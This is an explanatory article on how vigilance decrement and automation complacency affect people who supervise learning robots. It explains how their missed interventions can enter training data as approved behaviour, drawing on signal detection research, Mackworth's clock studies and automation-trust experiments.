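# Vigilance decrement and automation complacency in people who supervise learning robots

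## What does a robot's supervisor do, and how does silence become training data?

Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare events the longer they keep watch. Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Both ideas come from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and both apply to the fairly new job of supervising a robot that keeps learning while it works. The supervisor steps in to keep the robot out of trouble, and engineers train the next version of its control program on a record of when she did and did not step in. If she misses a failure, it may enter the training data as acceptable behaviour.

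In a warehouse, for example, a robot arm might pack customer orders into boxes while a supervisor watches, either beside the machine or over camera feeds in another room. Most boxes need no intervention. A few times an hour, the gripper closes on nothing or a carton flap folds the wrong way, and she takes the controls, fixes the problem and hands control back. A computer logs the camera images, the movements and whether each command came from her or the robot. That night, engineers retrain the robot on the log, and it starts work the next morning with an updated program.

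Warehouses already run something close to this. Ultra's robots package e-commerce orders across the United States, and a remote team intervenes when they have trouble. The interventions supply data for the next model. In a post published by its model supplier, Physical Intelligence (2026), Ultra reports that one robot worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of working time, a person controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

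### The cycle of deployment, intervention and retraining

The program that the engineers retrain is called a policy, a learned mapping from what the robot senses to what it does next. A first policy usually comes from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person operating the robot through the whole task. Training adjusts the policy to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation, but the copy is never perfect. Small errors carry the robot into situations that no demonstrator entered, where it has no example to copy and makes further errors.

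An older remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets a half-trained policy run and has an expert label each situation it reaches with the action she would have taken. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argued that people label poorly when they do not fully control the machine, because they never feel the effect of their commands. In their driving experiments, the policy drove until the expert judged the car unsafe. She then turned the wheel to take over, steered back to safety and pressed a button to return control. Only her steering during these recoveries was added to the training set. In simulation, the resulting policies left the road and hit obstacles less often than policies trained with DAgger or by simply copying the expert.

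The supervisor intervenes by stopping the robot or taking control of it. Any stretch of operation without an intervention is silence. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) built the training cycle in *Robot Learning on the Job* around this distinction. They train a first policy on a small number of demonstrations and deploy it under human supervision. They add all the data from deployment to a growing dataset and train the next policy on it while the current one keeps working. The new policy then replaces the current one, and the cycle repeats. They label each recorded step as coming from a demonstration, the robot or an intervention.

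Retraining can also happen while the robot is working, instead of nightly. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) update the policy after every five runs that the operator has confirmed as successful. A complete session on a task such as folding a towel or packing a chain into a box takes less than an hour.

### Why engineers want interventions

The first advantage of learning from interventions is that a person operates the robot less of the time. *RoboCopilot* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two ways of collecting data on a toy kitchen task in which a two-armed robot opens a cabinet, takes out a tomato, puts it in a pot and turns the correct dial. When the 45 recorded runs were all demonstrations, a person operated the robot for every step, and the trained policy never completed the sequence. When the 45 runs included interventions, people operated the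 robot for 52% of the steps, and the policy completed the sequence in 30% of trials, which is still poor.

The second attraction of intervention data is that they cover the robot's own mistakes and a way to recover from them, because an intervention begins where the policy went wrong. A skilled demonstrator would rarely show these. Such data seem to matter more as the robot improves. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) reports that in clothes-folding experiments, extra expert demonstrations brought diminishing returns while interventions at the policy's failures kept helping.

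This saved operating time, but somebody still had to watch the other 48% of the kitchen steps to know when to step in. Accounts of the supervisor's effort can easily leave out this watching. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) defines the supervisor's burden as the number of switches to human control, multiplied by the sum of the delay per switch and the actions per intervention. The formula doesn't count watching, which is reasonable for a method meant to let the supervisor stop watching.

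### Who decides when control changes hands

Control is human-gated if the person decides when to take over, and robot-gated if the robot decides when to call for a person. Hoque and colleagues built a robot-gated system that estimates both how unfamiliar the current situation is and how likely the robot is to fail the task from there. To estimate unfamiliarity, it trains several copies of the policy and measures how much their proposed actions disagree. When either estimate crosses a threshold, control passes to the supervisor. She sets the thresholds indirectly, by stating how often she is willing to help.

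The two sides disagree about which arrangement is easier on people. Hoque and colleagues argue that human gating demands continuous monitoring, which becomes impractical when a few people look after many robots. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, argue that sporadic demands from a robot are also burdensome and can make its motion unstable. They say that letting the person choose when to intervene reduces, but does not eliminate, the strain of staying alert. Both can be right, since waiting to be called and watching continuously strain people in different ways. Liu and colleagues chose human gating because they wanted a person to guarantee that the task succeeded.

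The choice also changes the meaning of silence. Under robot gating, a quiet stretch means that the robot's own estimates stayed below threshold, and perhaps nobody was looking. Under human gating it is tempting to read the same stretch as the supervisor's verdict, and the mathematics encourages the reading. Kelly and colleagues write the combined behaviour of person and robot, more or less, as

executed action = *g* × (person's action) + (1 − *g*) × (policy's action),

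where *g* is 1 when the car is outside the set of situations the expert considers safe, and 0 otherwise. So a takeover depends on the state of the car and on nothing else. The hour of the shift does not appear, and neither does the supervisor's trust in the machine. Kelly and colleagues do add, in a footnote, that their method is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations.

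### What the log contains

Here is part of the packing shift, divided into segments of a few seconds each. The first two columns come from the log, and the third shows what a careful observer would have written down.

| Segment | In control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | robot | grasps a mug |
| 2 | robot | sets the mug in the box |
| 3 | robot | bends a flap inward |
| 4 | human | pulls the arm back and straightens the flap |
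| 5 | robot | grasps a glass bottle |
| 6 | robot | drops the bottle onto the mug |
| 7 | robot | closes the lid |

A learner could ignore the segments marked "robot", as Kelly and colleagues do. It could keep them with a note that the policy produced them, as Gu and colleagues do, who state that their tag is not a label of correctness. It could also treat silence as a judgement, inferring that segment 3 was probably bad because it came just before a takeover, and that segments 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 were probably fine because they drew no response. Spencer and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot's behaviour is "good enough" when the expert is not in control. This inference is attractive because supervisors are silent during most of what a working robot records.

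An approval label is a training label that marks behaviour as acceptable because nobody intervened. In the example, segment 6 gets an approval label even though it contains a failure, meaning behaviour that an attentive supervisor would have stopped. The supervisor did not take over, so this is a missed intervention. A late intervention, which comes well after the behaviour that called for it, does similar damage on a smaller scale, because the segments between the first sign of trouble and the takeover are also labelled "robot".

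Silence can also mislead engineers directly. Wu and colleagues found that the need to intervene falls as the policy improves, and they recommend using this decline to decide when to stop collecting data. Gu and colleagues also saw takeovers decline, but they use the decline only to measure the supervisor's workload, and they test the policy separately with no takeovers allowed. Their practice is safer because takeovers can decline when the supervisor tires as well as when the robot improves.

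### Four reasons for silence

A supervisor may leave the robot alone because she approves of what it is doing. Labeling her silence as approval assumes this reason, which is presumably the usual one when the robot performs well.

She may also tolerate behaviour that she would not choose herself. If the robot sets the mug down crooked but the box will still close, taking over may not be worth the trouble. Spencer and colleagues deliberately build this tolerance into their method, reasoning that there are often several ways to do a task and the user does not care which one the robot picks. But tolerated behaviour can be poor training data. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that real robots performed worse when trained on data that included the stretches without intervention, so they left those stretches out. They suspect that the robot's own runs were of lower quality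 on hardware than in simulation. Trained demonstrators collected those data, so inattention is unlikely to be the cause.

Other problems are not visible to her. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that an image may show an object's shape while leaving its mass, its friction or its contact with the gripper uncertain, and that a closed gripper does not confirm a secure grasp. They are writing about the robot's sensors, but a remote supervisor looking through the same cameras has the same difficulty. The bottle in segment 6 may have fallen behind the arm, where she could not see it however closely she watched.

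Finally, she may not be paying attention. She may have looked away, or be looking at the screen while thinking about something else. Vigilance decrement and automation complacency mainly concern this kind of silence. Unlike the other kinds, it can vary even when the robot's behaviour and the camera stay the same, so she may take over at nine in the morning but not at four in the afternoon. A better camera or a clearer agreement about what counts as good packing would not fix it.

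### Hits, misses and the vocabulary of detection

Psychologists describe a watcher's performance with signal detection theory, a framework for decisions based on uncertain evidence. The theory gives four possible outcomes for a robot's supervisor in each segment.

| | Supervisor takes over | Supervisor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot is failing** | hit | miss (a missed intervention) |
| **Robot is working acceptably** | false alarm (a needless takeover) | correct silence |

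The hit rate is the share of failures on which the supervisor intervenes. People usually want this number, but Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that it mixes sensitivity with the response criterion. In their account, the supervisor gathers evidence that something is wrong. Failures produce more evidence on average than normal behaviour does, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the ranges lie, which determines how well she can tell a failure from normal behaviour. The response criterion is how much evidence she requires before acting. A cautious supervisor with a low criterion grabs the controls at every wobble, while one with a high criterion waits until the bottle is falling.

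This account leaves out attentional lapses. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley model a lapse as a state in which the watcher's response does not depend on what is in front of her. A supervisor who acts only when she notices trouble would therefore stay silent during a lapse, whatever the robot does.

A hypothetical example shows why the distinction is hard to recover from a record. Suppose a shift contains 1,000 segments, 20 of them with failures. The supervisor catches 15 failures and takes over needlessly 5 times, so her hit rate is 75%. A month later it is 50%. If she has raised her criterion, and the evidence follows the usual bell curves, her needless takeovers should drop from five to one or none. If her sensitivity has fallen, they should stay near five or increase, depending on her new criterion.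 If she performs as before except that she stops paying attention for a third of the shift, she should make about three. One shift's counts are not enough to separate these explanations with confidence.

Gyles and colleagues point out that yes-or-no responses yield only two numbers, the hit rate and the false alarm rate, which cannot determine sensitivity, criterion, lapses and guessing all at once. Skinner and Giesbrecht note that when false alarms are already near zero, a stricter criterion and a loss of sensitivity look the same. Klein and Feltmate (2025) write in *The vigilance decrement* that a spell of inattention, which removes hits and false alarms together, is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity.

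A raised criterion also fits poorly among the four reasons for silence. It looks like tolerance because the supervisor saw the shaky grasp and let it pass, but she would have stopped it an hour earlier. A robot's log contains even less information than a laboratory record. The experimenter knows when each signal appeared, whereas the log marks only the failures that somebody stopped. Someone has to find the missed failures before calculating a hit rate.

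## Why do people miss more the longer they watch?

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied in the laboratory a problem that the Royal Air Force had found on patrol. Its radar observers flew for hours over the Bay of Biscay, watching a screen for the small blips that meant a German submarine. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book about military crews, the observers missed more blips the longer they had been on watch, despite extensive training and obvious motivation.

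### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face, one small step each second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a position, jumping twice the usual distance, and the participant had to report the jump. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that the pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about one movement in a hundred.

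Some participants watched for two hours without stopping. Their accuracy dropped by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more gradually until the end. Others watched for two half-hours with a half-hour rest in between, and the rest restored their performance completely. Mackworth also had some people wait for a telephone message while they watched the clock. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Another group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Warning them to expect more signals in that zone made no difference.

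Later studies with other tasks mostly found a decline of the same shape. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a 1974 review by Teichner, in which the decline is complete 20 to 35 minutes into the watch and at least half of the loss comes in the first 15. The size of the decline varies a good deal. Klein and Feltmate redraw the curves of three early laboratories that all used about 30 signals an hour. Detections fell from near 85% to about 75% in one laboratory, and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two.

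If these curves apply to robot supervision, most of the decline in a packing supervisor's ability to notice problems happens in the first half hour of working without a break, even if she doesn't feel tired.

The signals in these experiments usually vanish at once. Donald Broadbent, who did much of the early theoretical work, concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when the signal stays in view. This limit matters for robots because a supervisor has many chances to notice a carton flap that stays bent but only one to notice a grasp that slips for half a second.

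### Sensitivity, criterion and lapses

A supervisor's hit rate can fall because of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion or more lapses. Psychologists have argued about how much each contributes since 1963, when Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the effect of time on watch to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell when people watched for brief pauses in a clock hand's movement.

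Reviewers then tried to work out which tasks produce which result. Parasuraman concluded in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority. The average effect size was 0.73, which is fairly large by psychologists' conventions. For some years this result made loss of sensitivity look like a general feature of long watches.

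Many of those measurements, however, came from tasks with very few false alarms, where a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity. Thomson, Besner and Smilek tested this in 2016 by asking people to spot names of four-legged creatures in a stream of words. For one group they mixed in lures, which were names of creatures without four legs and draw more false alarms than names of ordinary objects. Sensitivity seemed to decline when they analysed all the responses together, but not when they compared only targets with lures. The criterion became stricter in both analyses. Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of the research and theoretical underpinnings*, replied that this kind of experiment is unsuitable for separating a stricter criterion from lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate also think that Thomson's group ignored much of the older literature, though they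 accept its point about false alarms.

A newer method avoids the problem by varying the strength of the signal. The experimenter plots how often people answer "yes" at each strength, which gives an S-shaped psychometric curve, and compares the curves from the start and end of the watch. Gyles and colleagues explain how to interpret the difference. If the criterion has become stricter, the whole curve shifts towards stronger signals. If sensitivity has fallen, the curve is less steep. More frequent lapses lower its upper end, because people miss even the most obvious signals. The lower end drops if people who are only guessing say "yes" less often.

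McCarley and Yamani compared curves in this way in 2021 and found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the method to data from 553 people who had done a different task, and found a stricter criterion and more lapses but no loss of sensitivity. They suspected that sensitivity fell in the 2021 experiment because people had to remember a standard and their memory of it faded, not because their eyesight got worse. Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, also found changes in everything but sensitivity when they moved the task online.

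In the largest test by McCarley's group, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026), 356 people watched pairs of small marks in flickering visual noise, 40 pairs a minute, and reported the occasional pair that stood too far apart. The researchers chose the speed and noise to bring out any loss of sensitivity. Over time, people adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a target, lapsed more often and made fewer positive guesses, but the data gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had seemed to show one, and traced that result to a badly specified statistical model.

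These studies are less independent than they look, because McCarley or Yamani worked on most of them, including the preregistered replication *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023). But Román-Caballero's group is separate and used a different task, so the result is probably not peculiar to one laboratory. Among the contrary findings, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an 18-minute experiment in which the standard sensitivity measure fell steeply, though less steeply when participants received feedback. However, an increase in lapses can also lower that measure.

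In all of these tasks, people look for something faint or slight. Supervising a robot often means judging something in plain view, such as whether a box is well packed. Gyles and colleagues studied a task closer to this. People saw four three-digit readings at a time and judged whether the set came from a higher-than-normal range. Between the first four minutes and the last four, they lapsed more often and were less likely to guess that the readings were high, as in the visual tasks. But their estimates also became more precise, and the net effect on their answers was small. A supervisor's hit rate could therefore decline more gently than the clock experiments suggest, at least where failures are easy to see but hard to judge.

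### Why the difference matters for a remedy

A hypothetical example shows the practical difference. Suppose the evidence that something is wrong averages 0 for normal robot behaviour, 1.5 for a subtle failure and 4 for an obvious one, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. At the start of the shift, the supervisor takes over when the evidence exceeds 1.5. The table shows her performance at that point and after each kind of change on its own.

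| | Obvious failures caught | Subtle failures caught | Needless takeovers, as a share of normal segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 99% | 50% | 7% |
| Criterion rises from 1.5 to 2 | 98% | 31% | 2% |
| Lapses in a fifth of segments | 80% | 40% | 5% |
| Sensitivity falls by a quarter | 93% | 35% | 7% |

A supervisor who adopts a stricter criterion mainly stops reporting subtle failures. She still sees them, so an engineer might get her to report them again by reminding her what counts as a failure or telling her what she has let pass. Lapses also make her miss a fifth of the obvious failures. To catch those, she would need someone to relieve her or an alarm that doesn't depend on her looking. A better camera view would help most if her sensitivity had fallen, which seems to be the least common of these changes.

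Gyles and colleagues conclude from the earlier curve studies that the stricter criterion accounts for most of the lost detections. Lapses account for fewer, but they could still matter more for a robot whose worst failures are obvious, such as a smashed bottle.

### Too much work or too little?

The longer people watch, the more they lapse and the less they act on. One long-running dispute about the cause is whether watching is too much work or too little.

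According to the depletion account, watching uses up mental resources faster than the watcher can replace them. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) measured the workload and stress that people felt during vigilance tasks and concluded that performance declines because effortful attention is limited. In their review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) cite several experiments in which more demanding tasks produced a steeper decline, and add that lack of sleep seems to make the effect worse.

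The resource-depletion account fits badly with Mackworth's telephone message, because a person who has run out of resources should not recover on hearing some encouragement. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues also count their 2026 experiment against it, because depletion should make signals harder to tell from noise, and that did not happen. The account's defenders have been vague about what runs out. Christie and Schrater proposed in 2015 that it is glucose, and that the brain keeps a reserve as glycogen, which it draws on when the task seems worth the energy. A reserve could explain the telephone result, but Hemmerich and colleagues say more experiments are needed to establish whether the fuel supply plays any causal role.

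The underload account attributes the decline to boredom. A monotonous task gives the watcher too little to think about, so she starts doing it by rote and her mind wanders. People report more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on, and they have done worse on a monitoring task alone than on a similar one combined with a second task. Experimenters have also improved performance by making the task more varied or engaging. But Grier and colleagues cite their workload and stress measures as evidence against mindlessness, and if boredom were the cause, making the task harder should not make performance worse.

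Older experiments with several displays gave mixed results. Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, and their detections declined from the first signal. Adams and his associates used between 6 and 36 signal sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although the watchers missed many signals throughout. Some researchers explain the difference by supposing that performance holds up best at a moderate level of demand. One recent experiment found this, but others have not always replicated it. It's hard to say where a warehouse supervisor would fall, because the demands on her can jump from very low to very high when three robots jam at once.

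Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a third account in 2015, called resource control. They suppose that the amount of mental resources stays constant, that the mind wanders by default, and that the control needed to keep it on the task weakens with time. The account explains how watching can feel like hard work while thoughts still drift. There is little direct evidence for it so far. Hemmerich and colleagues report a fairly small correlation between declining detections and declining control, and another study found no decline in control. The account also doesn't explain why control would weaken.

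One possible explanation is opportunity cost. On this view, the watcher constantly and unconsciously weighs what she gains by continuing against what else she could be doing with her mind, and the alternatives look better as the watch goes on and nothing happens. *Advances in vigilance research*, an editorial by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), points to new experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both the growth of mind-wandering and the loss of performance. But the radar observers were highly motivated and still missed submarines. Rewards during a watch have helped only briefly, and Mackworth's danger zone had no effect. It is also unclear whether the telephone message helped by motivating people. Shalev describes it as a motivating message, but Klein and Feltmate attribute its benefit to the interruption, noting that urging people to be especially attentive had no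 effect in Mackworth's work.

Lupiáñez and colleagues expect several causes to operate together. They are not neutral, since one of them, Smilek, helped devise the resource-control account. Still, the curve studies seem to favour accounts in which attention shifts elsewhere over accounts in which it wears out. If so, a supervisor's lapses would depend on how interesting the robot's work is as well as how long she has watched it.

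### Rare failures

None of these accounts explains the stricter criterion very well. A simpler explanation is that people learn how rare the signals are. Craig argued in 1978 that watchers begin by expecting too many signals and therefore say "yes" too often. As they learn the true rate, they say "yes" less often to match it, and both hits and false alarms go down. Craig found strong support for this in 30 published studies.

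The same reasoning implies that rare signals should be harder to catch even at the start of a watch. Baddeley and Colquhoun tested the effect of rarity in 1969 by showing people a row of six disks every two seconds. Some rows contained a target, a disk slightly larger than the others. The share of rows with a target ranged from 2% (about 36 an hour) to 36% (about 650 an hour). When targets were more common, people detected a larger share of them and made more false alarms, as a looser criterion would predict. Over the session the criterion became somewhat stricter, especially where targets were rare, and average sensitivity did not change.

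In the packing example above, 20 of the 1,000 segments contained a failure, which is also 2%. If retraining cuts that to 5 in 1,000, the supervisor has a quarter as many failures to catch, but she will probably catch a smaller share of them, even if she is fresh. This is separate from the effect of trust, which leads people to look at a reliable machine less often. She may be looking straight at the fumbled grasp and still take it for another harmless wobble.

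A supervisor's earlier experience may matter too. Several studies covered in *Vigilance and Target Detection* found that people who had practised with frequent signals later detected more than people who had practised with rare ones, however often signals appeared in the test. A supervisor who learned the job when the robot often made mistakes might therefore keep some advantage over one who started when it rarely did.

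People detect fewer signals, and their performance declines faster, when more harmless events go by each minute, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. They also do worse when events come at irregular times, because they cannot rest between them. A robot's movements are irregular, and on a fast packing line they are nearly continuous.

### Does the decline happen outside the laboratory?

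Hancock has argued that the decrement is iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. In this view, people's attention declines because an experimenter has imposed a pointless watch on them, so the finding mostly reflects laboratory conditions. Hemmerich and colleagues concede that laboratory tasks lack real consequences and that this can reduce motivation. They reply that drivers of partly automated cars also become worse at detecting critical events over time, and that researchers have seen similar declines in surveillance and military monitoring. Radar observers were also missing submarines before Mackworth built his clock, which counts against Hancock's argument.

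Hancock may still be right that people attend poorly to a watch they did not choose. But that explanation would also apply to a warehouse worker whose employer has her supervise a mostly competent robot for eight hours.

Hemmerich and colleagues also describe a mammography study in which the readers' sensitivity to signs of cancer did not decrease with time. They suggest that the high stakes kept the readers motivated, although high stakes alone did not prevent a decline in the radar observers. The study is the best evidence that the decline is avoidable in serious work, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the curve studies find that sensitivity is the most stable measure anyway, and readers with steady sensitivity may still adopt a stricter criterion and miss more. Second, experimenters have found that control over the pace helps people stay vigilant. Radiologists usually decide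 how long to look at each image, whereas a robot moves on whether or not the supervisor has finished looking.

Another objection is that the curve researchers often fit to the decline rarely describes individuals. This exponential curve falls quickly and then levels off, and it fits averages over many people well. Hemmerich and colleagues report that individual watchers' results fluctuate in ways it does not capture, and that some studies find no decline with time at all. Many other studies publish only an average for the whole session, so the pattern within it cannot be recovered.

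The half-hour figure therefore describes a group of supervisors better than any one of them. An engineer who discounted every supervisor's silence by the same amount after 30 minutes would discount it too much for someone whose attention held up and too little for someone who had stopped watching after ten.

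## Why do people check a reliable machine less?

Automation complacency depends on the machine's record and on what else the person has to do. If a robot has packed bottles well all week, its supervisor may answer messages during the first five minutes of a shift and miss a dropped bottle, before time on watch has affected her much. Rest restored the performance of Mackworth's clock-watchers, but it may not cure complacency, because a break doesn't change the supervisor's opinion of the robot.

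Complacency is hard to tell from fading vigilance by watching someone, because people look around less in both cases. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate the effect of having little to do from the effect of time on task. Twelve volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each large change in altitude, speed, heading or flap position followed a rule. Changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. Volunteers responded more slowly after long waits, even when the researchers allowed for time on task. Their eyes explored the display less both after long waits and late in the session, but blinks, eyelid opening and eye movements differed between the two conditions. The sample was small. The researchers call the effect of waiting disengagement because they varied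 the waits, not the autopilot's reliability. A robot that improves also leaves its supervisor with long waits.

### The 1993 flight simulation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) presented the first laboratory evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. Its reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed either low or high for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

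Two groups supervising automation began to differ after about 20 minutes. People whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose automation varied in reliability caught roughly four-fifths. Both groups had been watching for the same time, so time on watch cannot explain the difference. A good record cannot be the whole explanation either, because some people in the constant-reliability group had automation that was consistently poor. Perhaps constant reliability lets people settle into a fixed way of dividing their attention, while the changes kept the others from doing so.

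In a second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues gave people only the monitoring task. These participants detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. The people in the first experiment presumably could have noticed the malfunctions too, but they were looking at the steering and fuel tasks.

A packing robot's reliability is constant in roughly this sense if its policy changes only when engineers retrain it overnight. The 1993 result therefore applies most directly to a supervisor who has other work, such as watching several robots or packing boxes between takeovers. A supervisor who only watches one robot has less reason to become complacent, but her watch is long and dull, which produces the vigilance decrement. Giving her a second job to relieve the boredom could make her complacent.

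Aviation incidents also show the effect of competing tasks. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the American research organisation MITRE, describes an analysis of 143 incident reports. The major problem was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less frequent category. One example in the review is the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami, whose crew were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the aircraft was losing height.

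In some experiments, people check more and less reliable machines about equally. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (Foroughi and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays at once that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They caught fewer automation failures when their workload was high, but about the same share at all three levels of reliability. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among the displays. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people who monitor several displays by default trust the system as a whole. If so, a supervisor of three robots running different versions of a policy might watch the worst one no more closely than the best.

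The same participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Unlike a false alarm, a miss gives a person nothing to check. The robot dropping a bottle is more like a miss, since no alarm goes off.

### Experience, practice and instructions

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, mainly when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

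Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for other evidence. A person with this bias may follow bad advice or do nothing because the aid has raised no alarm. Training and instructions did not prevent it, and teams showed it as well as individuals. It seems fair to extend the finding about instructions to complacency in a robot's supervisor, whose typical error is doing nothing when nothing has prompted her, so telling her to watch carefully probably won't achieve much.

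An experiment with programmers partly supports the review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made an automatic check fail in two others, and had a silent defect, which passed the check, in the remaining two. The researchers had explained that the check covered only basic functions, but participants resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects. People who often delegated work to such agents did no better than people who rarely did.

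Skill at the underlying job did help. Beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The figures for beginners and advanced programmers are rough, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. In a warehouse, someone who knows how to pack a box well might likewise be a better supervisor than someone who has only watched robots for years.

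Participants also improved, catching 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. This improvement may not have come from practice alone. Between the two rounds, the researchers showed people how their first solutions had turned out, including the defects they had missed. Correct and defective tasks also came in the same order in both rounds, so some participants may have guessed where to look. People who supervise robots ordinarily get neither this feedback nor a repeated order of tasks.

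Explaining the machine's reasoning has limits too. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) asked 193 people to choose between two uninhabited vehicles on each of 120 missions. An automated aid recommended one, and its information and advice were reliable 65% of the time for some people and 90% for others. Some participants saw how the aid scored each vehicle, and others also saw how it had calculated the scores. The fuller explanation made decisions faster and more accurate, and it removed people's greater tendency to reject good advice from the less reliable aid. It did not reduce their greater tendency to accept bad advice from the more reliable aid, even though they learned after every mission whether the advice had been right.

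Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. Gawron describes a 20-item questionnaire that psychologists developed to measure this tendency through attitudes to automation. When Prinzel and colleagues gave it to 40 students in 2001, those who scored above the median were worse at monitoring an automated system and at steering by hand. Higher scorers were also more prone to boredom, with a correlation of about 0.6. Supervisors who readily trust a robot could therefore also be the ones whose minds wander during a quiet shift.

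### Trust before and after a failure

In interviews before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues heard from one user who at first examined the AI's work, and then handed the work over once it seemed to be doing a good job. There is nothing foolish about this. Past success is evidence of future success, and a standard formula gives a rough idea of how strong the evidence is. The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, suits an observer who starts with no idea how reliable the machine is. She estimates the chance that the next segment contains a failure as

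(failures seen + 1) / (segments seen + 2).

After 98 segments without a failure, her estimate is 1 in 100. If the next segment contains a failure, the estimate doubles to about 2 in 100 and returns to 1 in 100 only after another 99 segments without one.

The formula assumes that she sees every failure, but she counts any failure she misses as a success. This strengthens the trust that led her to miss it. Missed failures can make both her belief about the robot and the robot's training data wrong.

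People also seem to forget a failure much sooner than the formula recommends. In *Looks Fine to Me*, any alertness that a visible failure produced apparently lasted for only one task. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and different tasks fell in different positions, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Overall, participants resolved about the same share of silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

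Participants did not notice their own inattention. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to resolve. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on the ones where they succeeded. A record of how long a supervisor looked may be more reliable than her assurance that she was watching.

In other experiments, people hardly reacted when the automation failed. Gawron describes a series by Riley in which students could let an automated system do part of a computer task, sorting characters into letters and numbers. Only about 35% used it under normal conditions and 50% under high workload, but use did not drop after the system failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout the failure. These experiments measured whether people used the automation, not whether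 they noticed the failure, so some of the pilots may have noticed it and kept using the automation anyway.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research in which people instead trust automation too little. They expect it to be perfect, so they react too strongly to its errors and often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is. Many use it anyway to save effort for other tasks, so a supervisor may distrust a robot and still neglect to check it.

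A machine's early performance may matter more than its later performance. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes an experiment in which people worked with automation whose reliability changed from block to block and received immediate feedback on their performance. The initial reliability affected their trust, but trust did not follow the later changes and fell in both groups.

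This could cause particular trouble with a learning robot, because retraining can make a policy worse. Supervisors who formed their opinion of the robot during a good month may keep checking at the same rate after a bad update. The failures they miss then enter the log at a time when failures are more common.

### When does a miss prove complacency?

Researchers have often inferred complacency from missed failures. In their study of training length, Singh, Tiwari and Singh define it as the inability to detect an automation malfunction, so anyone who misses a malfunction counts as complacent.

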